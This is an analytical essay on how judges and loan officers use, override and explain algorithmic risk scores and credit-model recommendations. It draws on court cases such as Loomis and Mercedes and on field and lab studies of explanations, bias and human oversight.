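COMPAS draws on a defendant's criminal record and on answers to a long questionnaire. Northpointe, the company that sold it, kept the weights as a trade secret. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The COMPAS report given to the sentencing judge rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales, and the judge cited the rating when he sent him to prison. Loomis could check the answers listed in the report, but neither he nor the judge could find out how much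 any answer had counted.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016) but set conditions for using COMPAS. Reports must include several warnings for judges, including that the weights are secret, and judges must explain which factors other than the score independently support the sentence. This duty to explain does little to make judges state their actual reasons, because it only ensures that the record contains an acceptable reason besides the score, whether or not the score affected the decision.

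The PSA has only nine inputs, and its developer, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, published the points assigned to each. New Jersey has used it statewide since January 2017. According to *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), a decision of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, the inputs are the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, any pending charge, three kinds of earlier conviction, recent and older missed court dates, and earlier sentences of incarceration. The tool turns these into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity, plus a flag for a raised risk of violence.

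Only four of the nine inputs count towards the score for missing court. The table applies them to the 23-year-old arrested for theft, assuming that neither of his earlier arrests led to a conviction, that both cases are closed, and that he missed his court date this March. The last two columns apply them to a real defendant, Jonathan Mercedes, who faced one set of charges over a shooting and another over heroin.

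| Input | Points | The 23-year-old | Mercedes, shooting | Mercedes, heroin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge pending at the time of the offence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Any older missed court date | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Score | | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Totals of 0, 1 and 2 become scores of 1, 2 and 3. Totals of 3 and 4 both become 4, totals of 5 and 6 both become 5, and a total of 7 becomes 6. The results for Mercedes match the scores reported in the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018).

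If the judge learns that the 23-year-old was in hospital on the day he missed court, she can subtract the two points and see that his score would fall from 3 to 1, whereas with COMPAS she would know only that it should be lower. She can also see that his age doesn't affect this score, although it does matter on the other scale, where a 22-year-old gets two points and a 23-year-old gets none.

A judge can also see from the table what the score leaves out. Mercedes had missed court eight times between 2010 and 2014, and the tool gave him one point for all eight. Seven of those absences added nothing to his score, so a judge who considers eight missed dates worse than one is not counting the same fact twice.

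### A recommendation that the scores do not explain

New Jersey judges also receive a recommendation that the PSA's published points do not fully determine. It comes from a second set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, which combines the two scores with the current charge. For some charges, such as first-degree robbery and sexual assault, the recommendation is against release regardless of the scores.

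The man in *C.W.* was 20 and accused of attempting to sexually assault a child. He scored 1 for missing court and 2 for new criminal activity, yet the one-page report recommended against release without explaining how such low scores had led to that recommendation. At the appeal, his lawyers argued that the charge had triggered the recommendation automatically, and neither the prosecutor nor the deputy attorney general knew whether they were right. A judge could therefore have seen all nine inputs and still not known why the tool recommended against release.

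The published list of inputs helped the prosecutor point out what the tool had missed. The PSA ignores juvenile records, and this defendant had spent time in a juvenile facility after an earlier attempted sexual assault and two probation violations. The prosecutor argued that his scores were low partly because he had barely had time to acquire an adult record. Anyone who knows the inputs can make this kind of objection without knowing their weights.

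In 2018, the Supreme Court of New Jersey changed a court rule to make clear that a recommendation based only on the charge usually can't justify detention by itself. The exceptions are murder and crimes that carry a life sentence, for which state law presumes detention. Judges applying the rule therefore need to know whether the charge or the scores produced the recommendation, so this part of the explanation now matters legally.

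### Eight judges and a hypothetical defendant

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on what sitting judges do with an explanation. Its participants were eight state judges who already used the PSA and averaged 16 years on the bench. In video calls of about an hour, the judges thought aloud while deciding realistic but invented cases. They saw each defendant's charge, inputs, scores and recommendation, and chose among six options, from release without conditions to detention.

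The researchers then showed the judges counterfactual explanations. For example, a judge might read that the model would have recommended lighter conditions if the defendant had missed one court date instead of two. Each explanation changed a single input, so a judge could see how much the recommendation depended on a fact she considered unimportant.

At first, the judges mistook hypothetical changes to the defendant's record for real ones. One thought a hypothetical missed court date was a correction to the file. Others asked what the new pending charge was for, or which of two contradictory sets of changes applied to the defendant. Yacoby and colleagues warn that in a real court this mistake could violate a defendant's right to due process, because a judge might detain someone for a conviction that never happened.

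When the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they disregarded them. They saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant, and nothing about him had changed. After the first four interviews, the researchers added an interactive presentation with examples of how to use the explanations. Nearly all of the remaining judges could then explain the idea, but they still ignored the explanations when they decided cases.

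One judge did describe possible uses for the explanations. If one small change moved the recommendation several steps, this judge would ask what was wrong with the tool's arithmetic. The judge might also ask more questions in court about an input the recommendation depended on, such as the circumstances of an old missed court date. But the same judge said that a large jump could suggest the original recommendation was "not restrictive enough", so an explanation meant to show that a score is sensitive to small changes might also lead to harsher conditions.

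The researchers suspect that legal training is part of the problem. Lawyers learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes how the model would have treated someone else. This is plausible, but a study of eight judges using one screen design can't establish it. A table of points might work better because it describes the actual defendant, for example by showing that his missed court date in March added two points.

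An extra display about the model failed in this study, but that is weak evidence against visible inputs, because the judges had the input values throughout and used them heavily. Most said they paid more attention to the charge and the defendant's record than to the scores. One called the box with the inputs "more interesting" than the risk assessment, and another said it was the most important thing on the page.

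The judges' descriptions of their own reasoning may not be accurate, as Yacoby and colleagues acknowledge. Judges have a motive to play down a tool that might make their expertise seem less necessary. One judge who claimed to rely mostly on the inputs also said that a score of 1 or 6 settled the matter, and that he or she went back to the individual facts only when the score was in the middle. Another said he or she had been asked to follow the recommendations so that evaluators could test the tool. According to one of the researchers, who had attended the training, the instructors said only that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it. If that judge's orders cited only the facts of each case, they would omit a reason that the judge freely gave to an interviewer.

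### What judges tell an interviewer

In a larger set of interviews, judges used scores when they helped and ignored them otherwise. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of those handling pretrial hearings there, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. The courts used different tools, all of which included age, current charges and criminal record. Three also included education or employment, and one included the defendant's attitudes.

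Seeing the inputs led some judges to raise specific objections. One worried that her county's tool put too much weight on unemployment and on not finishing school, which are more common in some groups but don't make a person dangerous. Another dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack because the score came from a long criminal record. Supporters of visible inputs hope for objections like these. The first judge recognised a possible proxy for group membership without any chart.

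Judges don't always have time to look at the facts behind a score. Court staff told Esthappan that hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often about five. One judge said that when he saw a high score, he looked for the facts behind it to decide whether he agreed, but that when he had rushed into court unprepared, he opened the file and went straight to the score. Even if a court gave every judge the full list of inputs, the busiest would still decide from the score.

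Some judges openly said they used the score to deflect blame for their decisions. One admitted that when he disagreed with a victim who wanted a defendant jailed, he would tell the court that a risk assessment guided him. Many hearings opened with a statement that a validated tool guided the day's decisions. When the score didn't support the decision they wanted, judges said they were ruling "despite the" score and described the case in moral terms.

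The judge's admission supports the view that reviewers use a model's output as an excuse, and it is believable because it doesn't flatter him. But his excuse was the score, not the inputs. A defence lawyer or prosecutor who can see the inputs can at least dispute what the score is based on, which is hard to do with only a number from a "validated" tool.

Esthappan concludes that judges used scores to legitimise punitive decisions. But the most explicit admission concerned a lenient decision, and the judge who dismissed the 62-year-old's high score was also being lenient. The interviews show that judges use scores selectively, but they cannot show whether this makes outcomes more punitive or more lenient overall. Esthappan notes that the study did not measure release decisions systematically.

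An earlier national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, suggests another way that judges' decisions can differ from their beliefs. Of the judges surveyed, 63% said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, while 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% regularly made decisions that matched the recommendations without regularly agreeing with the scores. Some may have disagreed with the score but accepted the recommendation based on it. Others may have followed the tool to be consistent with their colleagues, a reason given by one of the eight judges in the think-aloud study.

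### Reasons for departing from a recommendation

New Jersey law requires a judge who departs from the pretrial recommendation to explain why in the document authorising the defendant's release. This is close to what supporters of visible inputs want, but a judge who follows a recommendation against release has no departure to explain. She must still find that the evidence justifies detention. Justice Albin pointed out in *Mercedes* that a judge must explain a release even when the tool advised detention solely because of a charge for which the law presumes release.

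The appeal courts enforce the rule. In *State v. Baker* (2017), the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent a case back because the trial judge had not written an explanation. In *C.W.*, the appeal court ordered the judge to supply one, and the judge did so within two days. The explanation again mentioned the defendant's low scores but not the recommendation the judge had rejected, so a judge can evidently comply with the duty to write an explanation without addressing the point at issue.

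*Mercedes* is a better example of how visible inputs can help. The heroin report gave the defendant high scores partly because it counted the shooting as a pending charge. The trial judge "look[ed] behind the numbers" and objected that Mercedes had not been arrested for the shooting and released before the heroin offence. Police had arrested him for both on the same day. The judge said that without the pending charge, the tool would have recommended release.

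The Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed that the tool's report was wrong and suggested that a clerical error, which dated the arrest four days late, might have been the cause. The judge had caught the mistake without having the official definition of a pending charge in front of him. He would not have seen it if the report had shown him only the scores, a 5 and a 6.

The higher court was less satisfied with his other reasons. He had treated two drug convictions as one because the sentences came on the same day, and he had given little weight to the nine missed court dates. He had also cited "very significant issues" with the identification of Mercedes as the gunman without saying what they were. The higher court wanted those doubts on the record so that it could review them. It sent the case back because it could not tell how much each problem had affected the decision. It is also unclear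 from the written reasons whether the judge had doubted the evidence from the start and welcomed the error in the tool's report, or had changed his mind only when he noticed the error.

A later case shows that citing a tool's inputs can lengthen a judge's explanation without adding much to it. In *State of New Jersey v. Ceatta A. Thomas* (2023), from the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, the defendant had allegedly pointed a gun at several people in a rage at a neighbour. Her scores were 2 and 1, but the gun charges produced a recommendation against release. The trial judge found the evidence extremely strong and the danger high, but still released her to home detention at her mother's house. The judge justified departing from the recommendation by citing her low scores and the fact that she had no violence flag and no pending charges.

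All three reasons came from the tool's report, and they overlap. A pending charge would have raised both scores and counted towards the flag, so the judge partly gave the same reason three times. The appeal court did not object to that, but it reversed the decision because the judge had ordered a mental health evaluation after release instead of before it. Outside review helped here because the appeal court could see that the explanation ignored the most important fact, even though nobody could say whether the low scores had really persuaded the judge.

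Appeals are an unusual sample because prosecutors choose which releases to contest. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, observed 330 virtual detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom and found that judges often departed from the PSA. Most defendants were detained or placed under the strictest form of monitoring, even when the PSA rated them as lower risks. Departures were associated with signs of danger, such as the number of alleged offences and whether the defendant was already under monitoring.

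The PSA doesn't count the number of current charges, so a judge who cites that number is adding information. A defendant monitored while awaiting trial, however, already gets points for a pending charge. A judge who cites the monitoring as a reason to go beyond the recommendation may be counting the same fact twice, unless she knows something about his behaviour under monitoring that the tool doesn't take into account.

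In *Judicial Reasonings & Decision-Making* (2025), Ahmadirouzbahani compared hearings in two New Jersey counties during the summer of 2020 and found significant differences in how judges explained their departures, even though both counties had the same tool and the same duty to explain. The cases may have differed, but local habit probably also affects what judges write. The study also found that judges chose considerations based on their own understanding of a case and did not simply adopt the lawyers' arguments.

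### A quarter of a million decisions in New York

Written explanations can't show whether a judge would have given the same reason for a defendant of another race, so it is important to look at patterns across decisions. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool uses seven factors to score how likely a person is to attend court, on a scale from 0 to 25. It recommended unconditional release for 88% of people.

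Judges followed recommendations for unconditional release in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. In felony cases, they were much more willing to follow advice against unconditional release. When the tool gave that advice in a violent felony case, they imposed conditions, bail or detention 96% of the time. Under New York law, judges must base these decisions on whether the person will return to court, and they can't detain someone as a danger to the public. People charged with violent felonies are, if anything, more likely than others to return.

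The tool recommended unconditional release at almost the same rate for each racial group. The judges' decisions in violent felony cases were less even:

| Violent felony cases in which the tool recommended unconditional release | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge released without conditions | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Adjusting for other differences between the cases, such as criminal history, reduced the gap in release between Black and white people from 17 points to 9, and the gap in bail from 15 to 6. Goh and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to judges who gave too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing. The tool had already counted both and still recommended release. Judges were about half as likely to follow the recommendation for people with no current address as for people who had been at their last two addresses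 for three years or more.

Suppose a judge sets bail and writes that the defendant has an old warrant for missing court. The reason is true, an outsider can check it, and it may be the judge's real one. But the risk score already includes the warrant, so the judge may be counting it twice. If warrants are more common among Black defendants because of past policing, the judge's extra caution widens the racial gap without any mention of race.

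Some of this extra weight may not be a mistake. Every violent felony defendant with at least 19 points gets the same recommendation, but attendance varies within that range. At the top of the scale, 96% of people attend every court date, and the rate is somewhat lower for those a little further down. Someone with an old warrant will usually be lower in the range than someone without one, so a judge who treats them differently may be responding to a real difference in risk. The size of the response is harder to defend, because 92% of the people charged with violent felonies who had the recommendation and were released attended every date.

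The remaining 9-point gap is not a precise measure of racial bias either. The data grouped together charges as different as robbery, homicide and kidnapping, so the researchers could not compare people facing exactly the same charge. They say the findings do not necessarily indicate overt bias. They also could not tell whether judges had looked at the tool's advice. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, which administers the tool, gives the results to the judge and both lawyers before the hearing, but a judge who never reads them will still agree with the advice some of the time.

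How often judges followed the tool's recommendations also varied widely by borough. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed a recommendation for unconditional release 72% of the time, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island, even though the judges had the same tool and worked under the same law.

### Influences that no order mentions

Some influences on judges are unlikely to appear in their written reasons. Several judges told Esthappan that they feared news coverage if someone they released hurt another person. Judges in one county called this the rule of not wanting to be in tomorrow's newspaper. Nobody blames a judge in the same way for detaining someone who would have behaved well.

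Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that judges became more likely to make stricter bail decisions than the tool recommended after a prominent event, such as when an unrelated defendant released by a local court was arrested for a violent crime. A judge can find something in the current defendant's file to justify the stricter decision, and she may not realise that the recent news made it seem more serious.

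They also found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, mostly no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the tool, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked. This is a reason to ask judges to explain their overrides, since good judges could write down the private information that helps them. Nobody has compared the two groups' written reasons to see whether a reader could tell the groups apart.

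### What a trial would have to vary

The strongest design would randomise which judges see a tool's inputs or weights, but no field study of sitting judges appears to have done this. The closest is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a court official received the PSA report in a random half of cases. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial and found that the report did not make decisions about cash bail detectably more accurate. Following the PSA alone would generally have led to worse decisions than the human ones.

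The report contained the scores, the recommendation and the defendant's answers on the nine inputs, so the trial tested them together. If the score misled officials and the list of inputs helped them, the two effects could have cancelled out. Officials could also learn much of the defendant's record from other papers in the file, with or without the report. The analysis examined decisions and did not test whether the report changed the reasons behind them.

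A court could run a more informative trial cheaply, because the PSA's points are already public. Every judge would get the usual report, and a random half would get a version with the points printed beside each input. New Jersey would have enough cases. Its courts held 14,016 detention hearings in 2017, the first year of the new system, and ordered detention in 57.4% of them. With half of the hearings in each group, the smallest change in the detention rate that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting is:

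2.8 × √(2 × 0.574 × 0.426 / 7,008) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

This is optimistic, because a judge who sees the points in one case will remember them in the next. The court would therefore have to assign each judge to one version for all cases. Because decisions by the same judge tend to be alike, the trial would detect only larger changes.

The PSA's cut-offs would also let researchers test the reasons judges give. A single missed court date adds two points if it was 23 months ago and one point if it was 25 months ago, though the two defendants are hardly different. Judges who rely on the score should treat them differently. If those judges cite the missed date itself as a worry equally often on both sides of the cut-off, their explanations leave out the score's influence. Printing the points might lead them to notice the cut-off and discount it, or at least to mention it when they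 explain why they departed from the score.

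## Loan officers and bank staff

Lenders can run trials that courts have not, varying what staff see about a model, letting them decide on real applications and tracking who repays. Two such experiments provide the best field evidence in favor of showing reviewers how a model works. A large European experiment with bank and personnel staff provides evidence against doing so, even though its participants saw how the model weighed every input.

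### An explanation and seventy facts

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. The experiment varied how much the company's evaluators knew about each applicant, whether they worked with an AI, and whether the AI's advice came with an explanation.

In the low-information condition, evaluators saw 12 facts that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. In the high-information condition they saw about 60 more. Arizona State University's *Better together: How AI plus people improves some decision-making* (2025) lists some of them: alcohol and tobacco purchases, online shopping, phone use, money spent on gaming cards, and how often the applicant visited cinemas, malls or hospitals. The article also gives default rates:

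| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Company's rate before it introduced AI | | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone | About 70 facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone | About 70 facts | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the AI and its explanation | About 70 facts | 3.1% |

Evaluators who had only the extra facts, or only the explanation, could not improve on the AI. With both, they achieved a default rate about two percentage points lower than the AI's. With 12 facts, an explanation brought the default rate about 2.5 points below that of unaided evaluators, but the AI alone would have done as well. Whether explanations help therefore depends on whether the baseline is a person or a model working alone.

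Lu and Zhang's explanation is that evaluators with both kinds of help rethought the case, connecting facts they had just noticed with others they had overlooked that could correct the AI's mistake. In an invented example, the AI's explanation shows that a woman's score fell because she spends nothing on online games. An evaluator with 12 facts can accept or reject that reason, but one with 70 might also see years of regular online purchases and decide that the AI had mistaken a lack of gaming for a lack of spending money. Participants in the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues had far fewer facts to work with, which may partly explain why charts led them towards the model's bias.

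Gaming did cause a gender bias at the company. The AI relied heavily on it to judge creditworthiness, and men play online games more than women, so gaming acted as a proxy for gender. According to Lu, the evaluators' rethinking tended to reduce the bias. This is a better result than the one with women's colleges, where reviewers followed the proxy. Perhaps loan officers find gaming an odd way to judge a borrower but think a poor college is relevant.

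But a narrower gender gap does not show that any evaluator noticed the bias. An evaluator who gives more weight to payment history will reduce the effect of gaming without thinking about gender. Lu and Zhang's main findings are about decisions and repayments, so they do not show what the evaluators would have said about gaming if a refused applicant had asked.

The default rates also need to be read alongside approval rates, which the university's article does not give. Suppose the AI approves 1,000 loans and 52 borrowers default. If evaluators refuse 100 of these people, including 24 of the future defaulters, 28 of the remaining 900 default, and the rate falls from 5.2% to 3.1%. But 76 people who would have repaid are refused too. The article also does not give sample sizes. By the formula used earlier for approval rates, a lender would need about 1,400 approved loans in each group to have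 an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5.2% to 3.1%.

### When the explanation does not fit the advice

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied when evaluators overrode an algorithm and whether they were right to. The evaluators judged loan applications with limited or rich information, and with or without the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone, by an amount that varied across the four conditions.

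Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small set of cases where it was wrong. Seeing the rationale made evaluators more selective about when they overrode the algorithm, though they did not disagree with it much more often. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm refused fewer creditworthy borrowers and did not approve significantly more people who then defaulted.

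Evaluators were especially likely to disagree with the algorithm, and to be right, when its rationale seemed to contradict its recommendation. For example, a model might recommend refusing two loan applications. For the first, it mainly highlights three late payments and heavy debts, which fit the recommendation and give the officer no particular reason to doubt it. For the second, it mainly highlights a steady job and a clean payment record. The model may have learned something unusual about such borrowers or made a mistake, and either way the file deserves a second look. Without the rationale, the officer would see only "refuse" on both files and have to guess which one to question.

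An invented set of 1,000 files shows how much better aim can matter. Suppose the model is wrong in 100 of them:

| | Without the rationale | With the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 105 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 55 | 75 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 45 | 30 |
| Mistakes in the final decisions | 90 | 55 |

The officer overrides only five more recommendations, yet the final decisions contain 35 fewer mistakes. The same numbers may explain why Wang, Zhang and Lu found that too much disagreement did harm. Only 100 recommendations are wrong, so an officer who overrides more than 200 must introduce more mistakes than she corrects, however well she chooses.

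In the biography experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, gendered words prompted extra overrides but did not help participants identify which recommendations were wrong. A contradiction between the advice and its grounds can be a sign of error in that particular file, so it is a more useful prompt than a general suspicion of the model.

It also gives the officer a specific reason to record, such as "The model refuses her mainly because of a clean payment record," which a supervisor can check. Still, the evidence covers which recommendations evaluators overrode, not the reasons they wrote down. An evaluator who reacted to a contradiction might have written "good character" in the file.

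Another finding complicates Baum and colleagues' argument about ownership. Evaluators disagreed more where people and the algorithm differed in how they made decisions, but lending did not improve as a result. An officer who rejects a model's weights may take more ownership of her decision without making better loans.

Some contradictions will turn out not to be real. A complex model can rightly count a high income against someone, for example when it does not fit the job on the form. Simple models would prompt officers with fewer such contradictions, because in a logistic regression a higher income always pushes the score the same way.

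The two field experiments should not count as independent confirmations of each other. They share two authors, a research grant and a nearly identical design, so they may even draw on the same loans.

### Explanations that make people follow good advice

Explanations can also improve decisions without helping people catch mistakes. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people online to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI, some had an AI without an explanation, and others had an AI with an explanation in the form of similar past cases, a display of input contributions, a rule, or a counterfactual.

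Displays of contributions did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of AI help. Counterfactuals raised accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, people who saw counterfactuals relied on it more and found the task less tiring. At least part of the gain therefore came from accepting good advice, which is useful to a lender but differs from the well-targeted disagreement in the field experiment.

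A counterfactual explanation can also hide a proxy from an officer. The woman who wants $12,000 has a total of −0.25 in the model that uses college, and her loan amount contributes −0.30. If her loan were 0.2 standard deviations above the average instead of 1.2, the amount would contribute −0.05 and her total would be zero, the lender's cut-off. "She would have reached the cut-off with a smaller loan" is therefore a correct explanation, though it doesn't mention her college. "She would have been approved if she had gone to a co-educational college" is also correct, and whoever designs the screen decides which of the two the officer reads.

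Cau and Spano also asked participants what had mattered to their decisions. Participants ranked the facts about the loan first, the explanation second, and information about the AI, such as its prediction and confidence, last. Yet high AI confidence made them significantly more likely to go along with the AI. Their ranking may still be accurate, since even the least important factor can influence a decision. But the result suggests that a loan officer who says she relied on the facts may be leaving out the effect of the AI's confidence.

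### Professionals who had been warned

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that these professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The researchers had shown them a great deal of information, so an inability to tell the two apart may not explain the result.

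Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had done two tasks beforehand. For the hiring version, they added up numbers for five minutes. For the lending version, each received the equivalent of €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to return. Participants' pay depended on how an applicant they had picked did on the addition task or how much that applicant returned.

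About a third of participants decided alone. The rest had help from one of two AIs:

- The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score.
- The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Participants with the generic AI read a warning that it used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also saw a table of how important each input was and which kind of applicant the AI favored. Then, for every pair, they saw each applicant's details with grades that roughly showed how much each detail contributed, so that "male" might carry two plus signs and "female" two minus signs. No group saw an AI's advice without these grades, so the experiment can't show whether the display made things better or worse, only that the display and the warning together were not enough.

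"As likely to follow" does not mean that they obeyed. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. The advice was still strong enough to change who lost out:

| | Choices between men and women |
|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women |
| Fair AI | No clear preference |
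| Generic AI | Favoured men |

The generic AI also moved choices against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals therefore differed from Lu and Zhang's evaluators in knowing less about the applicants, not in how much they knew about the model. They had only six facts and had to choose between two strangers, so they could correct the AI only by deciding to ignore the gender grade. It may be better to compare them with the microloan evaluators who had an explanation but only 12 facts, and who also added nothing to the AI's decisions. Other differences could matter too. The European lending task measured generosity in a game, and its participants received no feedback on whether their choices were good.

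Gaudeul and colleagues also asked participants, before they made any choices, to rate how important each characteristic should be and to name the type of applicant they preferred. Studies in this literature rarely collect this information. Participants who said they preferred one gender or nationality generally chose it more often. This link was about equally strong with no AI, with the fair AI and with the generic AI.

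So these professionals' statements partly matched their choices, and displaying the AI's weights neither strengthened nor weakened that connection. But the generic AI also shifted choices towards men, whatever people had said. A participant who had called gender irrelevant and later explained a choice by her stated priorities could have been sincere and still left out the AI's effect on her. The statements also described general preferences, not reasons for particular decisions. The study's evidence on those reasons came from interviews and think-aloud sessions with 13 volunteers.

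The volunteers saw themselves as representing their employers and expressed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. Fewer than one in a hundred participants joined these sessions, and those who did may be unusual. But people rarely admit unprompted that they would put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness, which makes the admission easier to believe. It also helps explain why knowing about a bias might change so little at work. Similarly, in Chan's experiment, people whose pay depended on repayment were less inclined to open the explanation.

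### Twenty-four officers who must give reasons

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. An AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The lender then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The officer must file a report that gives her rationale and any new information from the meeting, a kind of record that most of these studies lack.

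These officers often overrode the AI, which had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans they approved. Their loans were also about 27% larger than the AI advised, with lower interest rates and longer terms. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers earned the company an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with the 12,109 yuan it would have earned by following the AI. In 43% of cases, though, the officer's changes reduced the profit.

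The researchers sorted the officers' comments by topic, using three assistants to label 2,000 of them and a language model to label the rest. Officers did better compared with the AI when they wrote about a borrower's business prospects, family support, or the story behind a lawsuit or odd cash flow. One noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to help the business. Another explained that debts had risen to pay for renovating a family home and that the work was finished. In these comments, the officers name a specific consideration, and an outsider could check much of what they wrote. The comments also mostly contain information the model did not have, so they would be useful even to an officer who never saw its weights.

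The benefits were small. A comment about family support was associated with about 0.5 percentage points more profit, as a share of the amount lent, while profits relative to the AI typically varied by about six points in either direction.

The link between long comments and higher profit also doesn't prove that the comments gave the officers' real reasons. The researchers had to estimate the AI's profit by assuming that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on its terms. Nearly all of this company's borrowers eventually repay, so lending more usually earns more, and most of the officers' extra profit came from larger loans. An officer might decide to lend more than the AI advised for some unrelated reason, then write a paragraph about the borrower's daughters because so large a departure needs explaining. Her loan would show both a long comment and a higher profit, just as it would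 if the daughters had persuaded her.

Some influences on officers' decisions are unlikely to appear in their decision reports. Compared with the AI, officers earned about one percentage point less on loans to borrowers from their own hometown. They also did worse when they had fallen behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved, which a large screen in the meeting room displayed in real time.

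In July 2024, the lender began to judge officers on the default rate of their loans as well as how many they made. Afterwards, comments about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains than before, and hometown ties did less damage. Officers who had to answer for bad loans may have taken more care over what they found out or what they wrote. But the lender also separated its approval staff from its sales staff around that time, which may also have contributed. Some problems got worse after the change. For example, officers lost more on borrowers who already had loans elsewhere, whose cases are complicated and handled well by the AI.

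Officers who asked borrowers for documents that the AI had already processed, such as a business permit, did worse than usual, which seems to count against looking at a model's inputs. Chen and colleagues take the requests as a sign that officers distrusted the AI. But officers may have asked for more documents in doubtful cases, and the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other factors.

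### What staff understand, and what their bank will accept

The loan officers in Chen and colleagues' study worked with a model too large for anyone to read. German consumer lenders use much simpler systems, but their staff still misunderstand them. For *Crediting Humans* (2025), a study led from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues held 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. A typical system applies rules set by the bank's management and shows a green light to approve, a red light to refuse, or a yellow light to send the case to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system.

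These rules are simple enough to print on a sheet of paper, yet front-line staff called the system "AI", while managers explained that it did no machine learning. Some experts who worked in lending greatly overestimated what it could do. Züger and colleagues conclude that staff need to understand the system and their own part in it. A chart of contributions would not give staff that understanding by itself. An officer who believes the system has learned from millions of borrowers will interpret a bar in the chart differently from one who knows that a manager chose the number.

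The interviews also contain very good reasons for an override. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily cover the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. The adviser's objection rests on a fact that anyone could check against the severance agreement. It also requires knowing that the system uses current income, which an adviser can learn from a list of inputs without seeing the weights.

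Other reasons would be much harder to examine. One adviser complained of colleagues who turned down a customer because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. A researcher recalled a lender's representative saying at a conference that the bank will refuse a loan if an employee has a bad gut feeling about an applicant who looks fine on paper. If a bank accepts a gut feeling as a reason, its staff have no incentive to work out what the feeling is based on, whether or not they are shown a chart.

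Züger and colleagues add that staff who fear serious consequences for a single mistake may be less willing to depart from a recommendation. The European professionals wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) proposes giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A lender could fairly easily give staff data on defaults among the loans it made.

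### Half of the record

The Chinese lender's reports are the closest to what an auditor of reasons would want, but they exist only for approvals because China's data protection law bars the company from keeping information about rejected applications. US law, by contrast, requires lenders to state reasons when they refuse credit but not when they grant it. A lender that followed only the minimum rules in either country would therefore have reasons for only one kind of decision. An auditor needs both to find out whether an officer treats a short job history as decisive for women and trivial for men.

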